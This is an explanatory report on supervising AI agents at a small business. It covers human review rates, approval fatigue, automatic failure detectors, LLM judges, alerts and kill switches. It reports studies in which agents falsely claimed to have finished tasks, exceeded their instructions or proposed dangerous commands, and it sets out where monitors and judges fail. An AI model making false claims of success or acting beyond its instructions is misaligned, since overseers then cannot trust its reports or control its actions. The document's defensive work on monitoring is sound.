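Participants found the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks (about 45%) and fixed it in 28 of them (39% of all tasks). They identified the obvious defects readily, but there is no comparable rate for these because nobody could move on until the checks passed.

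People who missed a silent defect were usually confident in the code. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. An owner's confidence after checking an agent's work is therefore weak evidence that the work is right.

Successful checkers took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, and they tested the particular thing that could be wrong. In one task, the program had to add up customers' charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A checker who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code could easily miss this. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposed the error, because the total should have been zero.

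Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of these their extra checking was too general to test any particular requirement. In 35 tasks they produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the result and did not recognise the defect.

Knowing the subject seems to help. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true at the bicycle shop, the best person to read the email agent's replies is whoever knows the returns policy, even if a colleague knows more about AI.

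### Answers with a record of the steps

An obvious way to help reviewers is to show them how the agent reached its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to answer questions and displayed its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

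In the first study, participants used this display as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

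The next study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart easily gives that impression, because it shows that the agent looked up a price but not whether it was the right one.

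In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the full record alone with the full record linked to the list of requirements and assumptions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% without it, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers either way. The difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the record.

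The list also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. These are rough estimates from 12 participants, but a display that saves time and raises confidence without catching more errors could easily lead an owner to stop checking too soon.

In all of these tests, the work contained an error for the reviewer to find, but omissions are harder to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that a lawyer can look up an invented citation in an AI-drafted document, but can find an important court judgment that the AI left out only by doing the research again, because nothing in the document points to it. Likewise, a purchase order that lacks brake pads looks like any other, so the shop's owner would have to check the shelves to find out that they were missing.

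### Approval requests

Some software pauses an agent and asks a person to approve its next action. This can prevent even an instant deletion, if the person reads the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone does not prove that this happens, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

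In a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding job in a practice project, and replaced one of the agent's requests in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also had no data of their own to lose. An owner might take more care with the firm's only customer list, but would have to catch far more dangerous commands than the testers did to protect it reliably.

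Suppose the bicycle shop's owner has to approve each of the 30 payments made a day, and stops 13.6% of the wrong ones. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, the owner will take about 25 working days on average to stop the first, compared with 20 in the earlier example of checking five invoices a day. Approving every payment almost automatically therefore catches errors more slowly than reading a sixth of the invoices properly, and it leaves the owner thinking they have checked them all.

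An approval request may also give the user too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the software approve actions automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a program to run without showing what the program would do to the files. The bicycle shop's payment list also gives too little information to judge.

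*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with the participants most like a shop owner, 113 people who lived in the US and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

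The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven unrequested actions. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. Most of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they thought it was useful. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because the descriptions were in plain language and there were only 18. But people can also approve an unrequested action deliberately, so the 60% doesn't measure only what they noticed.

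Another 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. They received fewer requests than the people asked to approve every action, about 11 instead of 18, so fatigue does not explain why they did worse. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable. "Never" rules worked without anyone's attention, but participants seldom chose them.

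### Why attention fades

Researchers described the problems of supervising machines long before language models existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that when a machine takes over routine work, the person who must step in if it fails gets less practice at that work. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because it is usually right, and so are more likely to miss its errors.

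The coding experiment may contain a small example of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop does fit the interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where software practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are.

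Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so the person takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. The person also does less of the work themselves and gradually loses the skill needed to judge the agent's work. If developers train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

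The experiments above support the claim about shortcuts well. The evidence for lost skills is thinner, and Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early results from people writing essays with AI. They infer the possible effect of training on approvals from related problems and do not show it in agents.

Participants in the browser study worked faster with the improved display but caught no more wrong answers, which suggests that better displays won't solve the problem. It is more plausible that people will adapt, as they did when they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues disagree, arguing that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

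Some evidence suggests that people adapt. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often, but aimed more of them at something that could be wrong. Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run without approving individual actions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Usage figures cannot show whether this is complacency or a sensible move from approving every step to stepping in when needed.

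Whether people adapt probably depends on whether they find out what they missed. Between the two rounds, the coding participants saw which of their first three programs had failed. The shop's owner learns of a missed error only if a customer complains or someone finds it later. Without that feedback, the owner would grow more confident after a long run of apparently good replies but wouldn't get better at catching errors.

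### Which value of s to use

A shop owner has some advantages over a programmer in a laboratory. Emails are short and in plain language, and the owner knows the products, the policies and some of the customers. A refund outside the returns policy may stand out at once.

Other differences make the owner's job harder. Laboratory participants spent several minutes on each task, knew that someone was studying their work, and encountered faults often. Half of the answers in the final browser study were wrong, compared with 2% of the bicycle shop's replies in the earlier examples. The owner has a minute per email, has other work waiting, and must repeat the checks every day.

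What the owner can see matters at least as much as how carefully they read. If a reply appears without the courier's data, even a careful reader has almost no chance of noticing a wrong delivery date.

The values below are judgments based on the experiments, because none of them tested owners reading their own agent's emails. As before, the owner reads 10 of the day's 200 emails.

| How the owner reads | Reasonable s | Mean latency | Wrong replies sent by then |
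|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each reply with the order and the returns policy | 0.5 | 10 days | 40 |
| Skims the replies between other jobs | 0.15 | 33 days | 133 |
| Skims them after many routine approvals | 0.05 | 100 days | 400 |
| Cannot see the fault in the reply | 0 | Never found by reading | No limit |

The value of 0.5 is therefore a fair assumption only when someone reads carefully with the facts at hand, and even then it may be too high after months of routine. For ordinary skimming, 0.15 seems safer.

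The value of s also depends heavily on the fault. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the cases in which the program ignored refunds, but only 8% of those in which it wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. If the rates for the six programs were the chances of catching six different faults at a weekly review, the review formula would give a mean latency of about 14 days using the overall rate of 39%. Calculating the latency for each fault and then averaging would give 25 days, because the hardest fault to catch would last about 80 days. An owner who uses one value of s for everything will therefore underestimate how long faults last on average.

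These low values are compatible with Wu's finding that a reader noticed about 70% of the silent failures in one assistant, because a daily reader gets a new chance each day to notice a fault that continues. Even if s is only 0.1 at each reading, and one miss does not make the next more likely, the chance of catching the fault within 12 days is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. But the owner has only one chance to stop a wrong payment, at the moment of release.

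## Automatic detectors and their false alarms

An owner who skims an agent's output misses most faults, and nobody reads it on a Saturday night. Software can check every run at any hour. But Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

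A detector can miss a failed run or flag a healthy one. Its false alarm rate is the share of healthy runs it flags. A simple detector can do as well as an elaborate one, or better, on both counts. In a comparison on the same runs, simply recalculating the agent's sums caught more failures than a statistical monitor did and raised no false alarms.

### Heartbeat and completion checks

A heartbeat check raises an alarm when an expected message fails to arrive. The bicycle shop's stock agent could send a message to an outside service at the end of each nightly run, and the service would alert the owner if nothing had come by 3 a.m. This catches an expired password, a crashed computer or a job that nobody scheduled. The check needs only a deadline, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work, so it would miss a mistaken order for 10,000 brake pads if the run finished on time.

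The email agent has no fixed schedule, but the shop could send it a test question every morning and expect a reply within ten minutes.

Ordinary error emails are no substitute for automatic detectors. Parabola, a tool for building automated workflows without programming, emails its user by default when a run fails but not when it succeeds. A run that never starts has not failed, so it presumably produces no email. The user can ask for an email after every run, but then has to notice when one is missing.

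The heartbeat check should run on a different machine from the agent. In Wu's personal assistant, a malformed character crashed the program that monitored the other programs, and it stayed down for seven days. Somebody later shut down the Mac that the assistant and its monitor both ran on, so both stopped.

A completion check tests whether a finished run contains what it should. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used a five-line program that flags a run if it ends with an empty message or with a tool request and nothing after it. Of 30 runs without planted faults, seven stopped silently before the job was done. The program caught all seven and flagged none of the healthy runs.

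A completion check shouldn't rely on the agent's own claim to have finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from a customer-service test with simulated customers. In 616 of them, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as processing a refund. These false claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani notes that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways too.

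Customers can be satisfied with a run that failed. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated customer asked a shop's agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported success and the customer was satisfied, but one order was unchanged.

### Reconciliation with an outside record

Reconciliation compares the agent's account of its work with a record that the agent does not write. The bicycle shop can compare its paid invoices with the bank statement, and its computer stock records with a shelf count. A refund that the agent promised but never made has no matching entry on the statement. A shelf count reveals a shortage of brake pads that the agent failed to order.

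*FinBalance* (2026), an accounting test for AI models, scores them in a similar way. It uses a fixed ledger program to apply a model's journal entries to the opening balances, then compares the resulting balance sheet with the correct one, which the test's designers know because they generated the accounts. A real firm has no known correct balance sheet, so it has to use its bank statement or stock count instead.

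Reconciliation catches an agent's mistake only if the mistake makes the organisation's records differ from the outside record. If the invoice agent pays Hartley Cycles instead of Hartley Cycle Parts, the shop's accounts and the bank statement agree, because both show the wrong payee. A monthly statement from Hartley Cycle Parts would show that the invoice was still unpaid.

Most false alarms probably come from timing. A payment entered on Friday may not reach the bank until Monday, so a comparison on Saturday shows a difference that is not an error. Allowing three working days for each item to appear would remove most of these alarms but delay detection by up to three working days.

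A simple count can expose a long failure. For about five months, two jobs in Wu's assistant sent notes to a program that discarded their content, saved a meaningless fragment and reported success, which produced 327 such notes. The operator found the fault while checking something else, because a count that should have been positive was zero. In another case, a digest gave the number of sources analysed as 19, although four of them had never reached the model. Wu now requires a test that compares every reported count with what happened.

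### Rule limits

A rule limit raises an alarm when a number passes a fixed value, for example when there are more than 10 refunds in a day or an order exceeds £2,000. Someone has to choose what to measure and where to set the limit, so the alarm can miss changes that nobody chose to measure. In a composite example from Bajaj, a system's answers grew longer, no alert existed for length, and the team noticed three weeks later while going through old support tickets.

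An error limit that suits most customers may be useless to a small one. Zapier, whose software connects other programs, automatically turns off a workflow that has run more than 20 times in seven days if 95% of its runs produce errors. The bicycle shop's stock agent runs seven times a week, so this rule would never stop it, even if every run failed. The invoice agent runs often enough for the rule to apply, but it could continue with errors in 90% of its runs.

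The rule also counts only what the software records as an error. According to Zapier's instructions for developers, a failed request does not show up as an error in the workflow's history if the other program responds with a success code.

Rule limits can raise false alarms when the meaning of a number changes. One rule in Wu's assistant compared the number of items a report rated with the number it received. A change of format made this comparison meaningless, and four months later the rule discarded a sound report and sent the user an alert instead. Commercial products can also raise false alarms. In May 2026, a fault at Zapier sent some customers incorrect warnings about high error rates and may have paused their workflows, according to Pingoru's *Zapier incident* (2026).

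Wu wrote five rules that search text for plausible failures, including one that flags error codes in a digest and another that flags repeated filler. The rules caught all six known faults in a set of stored examples and flagged none of the four sound digests, but they missed all four faults of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance. On the first live run, the repetition rule flagged a star rating that about ten sources legitimately shared, and Wu had to correct the rule.

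### Statistical monitors

A statistical monitor compares each run with earlier healthy ones and raises an alarm if the difference is too large, so nobody has to describe the fault in advance. Dubey tested this approach on 2,823 agent runs, 770 of them by live agents with real tools. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small models that run on a local computer. All four are well behind the best current models, so the comparison between detectors is more informative than the failure rates.

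Dubey's main monitor works in four steps:

1. After each step of a run, software turns what happened into a list of numbers. They describe the text, how certain the model was of its words, and the action, including which tool it used, how long it took and whether it returned an error.
2. A small prediction program, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next list.
3. The monitor measures how far the actual numbers are from the prediction. This is the step's surprise, scaled so that an ordinary step scores about zero.
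4. The monitor keeps a running total of the surprises and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The running total is called a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − allowance).

The allowance is a small amount subtracted from the total at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. A single step with a surprise of 3 raises the total from zero to 2.5, and five steps with a surprise of 0 bring it back to zero. But if every step has a surprise of 1, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes the threshold at the ninth, even though no single step looked alarming. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long healthy stretch does not hide a later fault.

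The monitor keeps separate totals for the text, the model's certainty and the actions, and uses the highest. Dubey applied the monitor to other healthy runs and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, usually 5%, exceeded it.

How well this worked depended heavily on the kind of failure. Dubey reports results for nine sets of runs, not all of which contained every kind:

| What went wrong | Share of failures caught |
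|---|---|
| The agent repeated the same steps | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors piled up | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine sets |
| The agent abruptly changed its goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| A tool returned garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A tool returned the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

When the monitor also measured the content of tool results, it detected 59% of corrupted content, up from 28%. It still couldn't detect a wrong but plausible number, and it missed slow changes in goals. Nothing about the bicycle shop's wrong delivery dates would trigger it, because a dispatch date looks like any other date.

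The monitor also needs several steps to accumulate evidence. When a run continued for nine or more steps after the failure began, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler method that judged each step separately. When at most three steps remained, the advantage was only 9 points. In an outside collection where 61% of the failures ended within three steps, the monitor caught 4.8% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. The shop's email agent usually finishes in two or three steps, so the monitor would have almost no evidence to accumulate.

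The monitor's most serious problem for a small firm is that it works only for the agent it was fitted to. Dubey measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Dubey fitted the monitor to one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.527 and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to healthy runs from the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

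A vendor may change the model inside a help-desk program without asking its customers. The bicycle shop would then get many false alarms until someone collected new runs, confirmed that they were healthy and refitted the monitor, which nobody at the shop could easily do.

### A second model as judge

Another option is to have a second language model read each run and judge whether it went wrong. The model can assess free text, and can even read a reply alongside the shop's returns policy. Setting it up takes little more than written instructions.

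Dubey tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 cases. It caught 55% of the failures (95% confidence interval: 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy runs. It caught all 21 abrupt changes of goal but only 18% of the failures caused by corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-data failures on the same runs.

Dubey had assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures and flag 2% of healthy runs, but the measured rates were much worse. One plan to save money was to call the judge only when the monitor flagged a possible failure. With the assumed rates, this plan would keep 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, but with the measured rates it kept 43%.

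Judge models are especially poor at spotting false claims of success. Advani tried five models and five ways of asking, and no combination reached an AUROC above 0.65. Giving the judge a full description of the task did not help. The judges tended to treat confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

When each method could flag 10% of the runs, a much simpler program that learned from word patterns in labelled examples found 72% of the false claims, while the best judge found 13%. Half of the program's flags were still false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. To avoid this drop, it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting. A small firm would take a long time to collect that many failures.

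Newer judges may be better. In one *GAUGE* example, a judge based on GPT-5.4 gave the lowest rating to an incorrect flight rebooking that had satisfied the simulated customer. But a judge that sees only the conversation cannot reliably tell whether the booking changed in the system, so access to the booking record would probably help more than a better judge.

A judge can also check an action before the agent takes it. In the experiment where human testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. In separate Anthropic tests reported by gu-log (2026), the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

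At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a run of 100 actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the mistakes are independent. The agent can usually find another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking a person for approval, so an unattended agent might wait until morning. The check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems, and an email with the wrong delivery date would probably pass.

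Language models used as judges report faults that don't exist, as well as missing real ones. Wu's checker sends suspicious digests to a language model, which once reported that a complete digest had been cut off because the software had given it only the first 2,000 characters. Wu now discards any reported fault that does not quote the digest word for word.

Wu recorded ten silent failures of the checker itself, none of which showed up in ordinary operation. In one, the switch meant to turn on its alarms was not connected to anything. By 5 October, the repaired checker had flagged nothing in 68 daily checks with the alarms on. During that time, Wu noticed two false source labels in a digest, which the checker had missed, and wrote a new rule for them the same day.

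### Recalculating the answer

Some answers can be checked without a model. Dubey wrote a program that took the figures an agent had received from its tools, recalculated the total, and compared it with the agent's answer. A separate coverage check confirmed that the agent had made every tool request the task required. Dubey then compared these checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs:

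| Detector | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recalculation | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculation and coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The comparison is biased towards the checks, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in these runs. But the unchanged checks also did well on 120 new runs. Recalculation caught 54% of the failures, or 93% combined with the coverage check, and neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. On a different model, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. The monitor had needed refitting to work on that model.

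Another simple check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the failures caused by corrupted data. When it flagged a run, it nearly always did so within one step of the onset.

Recalculation does well because each check is narrow. At the bicycle shop, comparing each reply with the courier's data would have caught the wrong delivery dates in the first reply on Thursday evening. The shop could also check that an invoice's items add up to its total and that the bank details match those on file. But recalculation can't show whether an unusual refund was fair, and somebody has to write a separate check for each kind of answer.

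A check that identifies what went wrong can also help to correct it. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This corrected 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. The overall success rate rose from 52% to 73%. At the bicycle shop, this would help only if the software ran the check before sending the email or preparing the payment.

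### How many alarms are real

Because most runs are healthy, a false alarm rate of 17% produces many false alarms. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 10 fail. The monitor catches 54% of the failures, or about 5. It also flags 17% of the 990 healthy runs, or about 168, so only about 3% of its alarms are real.

| Detector | Real failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
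|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | about 5 | 168 | 3% |
| Judge | about 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Recalculation and coverage check, no false alarms | about 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Recalculation and coverage check, highest plausible rate | about 10 | 47 | 17% |

The last row is there because zero false alarms in 63 runs does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were just under 5%, a test of 63 healthy runs would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, after no false alarms in n healthy runs, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 63 runs this is 4.8%, or about 47 false alarms among 990 healthy runs. Including the 64 healthy runs from the later test lowers the limit to 2.4%, or about 23 false alarms.

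The bicycle shop's email agent sends 200 replies a day, so a 17% rate means about 34 false alarms daily. If 2% of the replies are wrong, that makes four a day, and the monitor also flags about two of them. Checking all the alarms at a minute each would take more than half an hour, and the owner can spare only 20 minutes. The owner would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

The same rate is much less of a burden for an agent that seldom runs. The nightly stock agent would trigger about one false alarm a week, which the owner could easily check.

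Raising an alarm only when the monitor and the judge both flag a run would reduce false alarms. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 8 of the 990 healthy runs would trigger an alarm, but only about 3 of the 10 failures would. The number of failures caught would probably be even lower, because the two detectors tend to catch different kinds of failure.

### Why test scores look better than everyday results

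Test sets often contain far more failures than everyday work does. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector that caught 63% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs. In the test, 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so 98% of the alarms were real. They calculate that the same detector's share of real alarms would fall to 25% if one run in 20 failed, and to 6% if one in 100 did.

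A detector's score can also reflect how long a run is. Failed runs tended to be longer, so counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716 on a larger set of 660 runs. The best single signal, taken from the model's internal activity, reached 0.787, but only 0.679 after a correction for length. A firm that rents a commercial agent usually can't see this internal activity.

A detector's score can also depend on which model plays the customers in the test. A detector that read only the agent's text had an AUROC of 0.805 with one model and 0.547 with another. A score from simulated customers may therefore poorly predict how a detector would perform with the bicycle shop's real ones.

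The same problem affects tools meant to find the step where a run went wrong. In three of the test sets, a rule of always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, largely because the labels marked the failure at the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance. Such a tool's test score is therefore not reliable evidence that it can show an owner when a fault began.

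Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor like theirs should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review. This makes sense for the bicycle shop, whose owner already reads 10 emails a day. If the owner chose those 10 from the replies that Dubey's monitor flagged, about 6% of them would be wrong instead of 2%. An owner who spots half of the errors would then find the first one in about 3 days instead of 10. False alarms would add no reading time, because the owner would still read only 10 emails a day.

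This calculation assumes the monitor works as well on short email runs as it did in Dubey's comparison, which is doubtful. The owner would still need to pick some of the 10 at random.

### What a firm without engineers can set up

Many agents come with little monitoring. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and agent-building tools as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. Agent-building tools, such as those from Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI, generally left safeguards as optional extras for the customer to add.

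Current products include a few more detectors, though some are off until someone sets them up:

- **Zapier:** by default, Zapier emails the account's address when a workflow produces an error.
- **Google Workspace Studio:** Google's tool for building automated workflows keeps a history of runs and whether they succeeded, and a daily limit caps the total number of runs. Administrators can also require approval for sensitive steps. An alert for unusual activity, such as more than 100 runs in an hour, works only after an administrator creates it.
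- **Claude Code:** Anthropic's check on risky actions has been the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the check to most of its Claude apps.

These features mostly catch recorded errors, unusual volume and dangerous actions. None of them would normally flag a polite email with the wrong delivery date, so the bicycle shop would have to add its own checks:

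| Detector | What the shop could set up | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat check | An alarm if the stock agent has not reported by 3 a.m. | The owner, with an outside service |
| Completion check | A daily comparison of emails received and replies sent | Any member of staff |
| Reconciliation | A weekly match of payments with bank and supplier statements, and a count of some shelves | The bookkeeper |
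| Rule limits | Alarms for orders above £2,000 or more than 10 refunds a day | The owner, if the software has the option |
| Recalculation | A comparison of delivery dates in replies with the courier's data | A freelance programmer |
| Judge | A second model that compares replies with the returns policy | The owner, after testing it on old replies |
| Statistical monitor | A daily ranking of replies for the owner to read | The vendor or a specialist |

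The first four rows cover a wide range of faults and need no programming. After those, recalculation is probably the best use of a small budget, because it had the fewest false alarms in Dubey's tests and did not need refitting when the model changed. A statistical monitor makes little sense for a ten-person firm unless the vendor maintains it.

Each detector also needs a test, because a broken detector looks the same as one with nothing to report. The owner can pause the stock agent for a night to see whether the heartbeat alarm arrives. They can also enter a made-up invoice with the wrong bank details to see whether anything stops it before payment.

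## Alerts and kill switches

After a detector finds a fault, the agent keeps running until an alert reaches someone who can halt it. If the alert arrives at 18:15 on Friday and nobody reads it until Monday, the agent runs all weekend, as it would have without the alert. Once someone recognises the fault, how quickly they can stop the agent depends on the kill switch, which is any prepared means of halting it, from pausing its schedule to revoking its credentials.

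### Getting an alert to a person

An alert can get lost after the detector has done its job:

share of failures acted on = share detected × share of alerts delivered × share of delivered alerts acted on.

Suppose 95% of the bicycle shop's alerts arrive. If the detector catches 96% of failures and the owner acts on 90% of the alerts, the shop acts on 82% of its failures. If the detector catches 54% and raises so many false alarms that the owner acts on only 30% of the alerts, the shop acts on 15% of its failures.

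Alerts can fail to arrive without triggering an error. Wu (2026) describes in a blog post how a user of the personal assistant complained in April of having received no research alerts for three days. Three scheduled jobs, including the watchdog that monitored the other jobs, had started without loading the system's settings, so they addressed their WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number. All 692 tests passed during this time, and no log recorded an error. Wu searched the code and found 51 commands that sent messages and discarded any resulting errors. Checking the settings file would not have been enough, because it contained the right number, so a reliable test has to confirm that a message arrives on the right phone.

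Each alert should go to one person first. ICAEW recommends that every agent have a named person responsible for its performance, its access and everything it does. A shared mailbox is a poor destination because everyone can assume someone else has read the message. It would be worse at the bicycle shop, where the email agent reads the shared inbox and might reply to the alert.

The message also has to make sense to someone who is away from their desk. "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" did not help the operators of Wu's assistant. A useful alert for the bicycle shop might read: "The stock agent has not finished a run since Thursday 02:00. No orders have gone to suppliers since then. To pause the agent, open the link below. Reply OK if you are dealing with this."

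If nobody replies within, say, half an hour, the alert should go to a second person. If each person has a 60% chance of seeing a weekend alert in time, two people raise the chance to 84% and three to 94%. The gain is smaller if they tend to be busy at the same time, for example at a staff party. The contact list also needs to be kept up to date. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, a guide for companies that run agents, warns of lists that name people who have left. It also warns of emergency instructions stored on the system that has failed, which a shop can avoid by keeping a printed copy by the till.

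### The outage with three failed alarms

Wu's assistant has a gateway, a program that passes messages between the assistant and its user's messaging apps. It once went down completely for nine hours. Wu had three separate alarms that should have revealed this, and each failed for its own reason:

1. One alarm could use two channels, including one meant for emergencies. A quiet-hours filter, which holds back messages at times when people don't want them, suppressed both.
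2. Another program checked at intervals that the gateway was alive. It wrote a warning in a log but sent no alert.
3. A script restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

If three alarms each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. That estimate depends on knowing how often each alarm fails. For example, an emergency channel that obeys the quiet-hours filter fails every night. A test message sent at 11 p.m. would reveal the fault before the owner discovers it during a real emergency.

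The outage led Wu to adopt a rule that an alert path must not depend on the thing that is failing. A failed gateway can't carry messages, so Wu's assistant now reports gateway failures through another route.

### The watchdog that was dead for seven days

The malformed character crashed the watchdog in Wu's assistant because the watchdog's script used awk, a standard text-processing tool, and the Mac's version of awk fails on such characters. The script also had a common safety setting that ends the whole program as soon as any command fails. Nothing was monitoring the watchdog, so it stayed down for seven days.

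Wu repaired the watchdog in two ways. It now raises an alarm if it crashes, and it regularly updates a small file whose age an independent job can check. The file check is more reliable, because a crashing program may fail to send an alarm. In another of Wu's incidents, a quirk in the Mac's old command software disabled this kind of self-alarm.

The bicycle shop can apply the rule by listing what each alarm shares with the agent it watches:

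| What the alarm and the agent share | What would silence the alarm | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The office computer | A crash or a power cut | A heartbeat service outside the office |
| The email account | An expired password | A text message or phone call |
| A limit on messages sent | An agent that sends too many | A separate account for alerts |
| The owner's attention | A long flight | A second person |

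An outside heartbeat service could fail too, but the shop doesn't need to keep adding services to monitor each other. If the shop repeats the one-night pause every month, it can test the rest of the alert path along with the heartbeat check.

### Night alerts and false alarms

Some faults can wait until morning. If 2% of the email agent's replies are wrong, about three wrong replies go out between 17:00 and 9:00, which warrants only a line in a morning message. An agent that spends money as fast as the hobbyist's agent on DN42 did, about $272 an hour, would spend more than $4,300 in the same 16 hours, which warrants a phone call at any hour.

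A false alarm at 2 a.m. annoys people far more than one at 2 p.m. If a statistical monitor raises a false alarm about the stock agent every week, the owner can easily check it by day, but at night it would wake them for nothing. Most people would silence the phone within a month or two and then miss the real alarm too. The nearest experimental evidence is Anthropic's test of approval requests, in which testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on. The testers were answering requests on a screen, not alarms at night, but their refusals probably declined for a similar reason.

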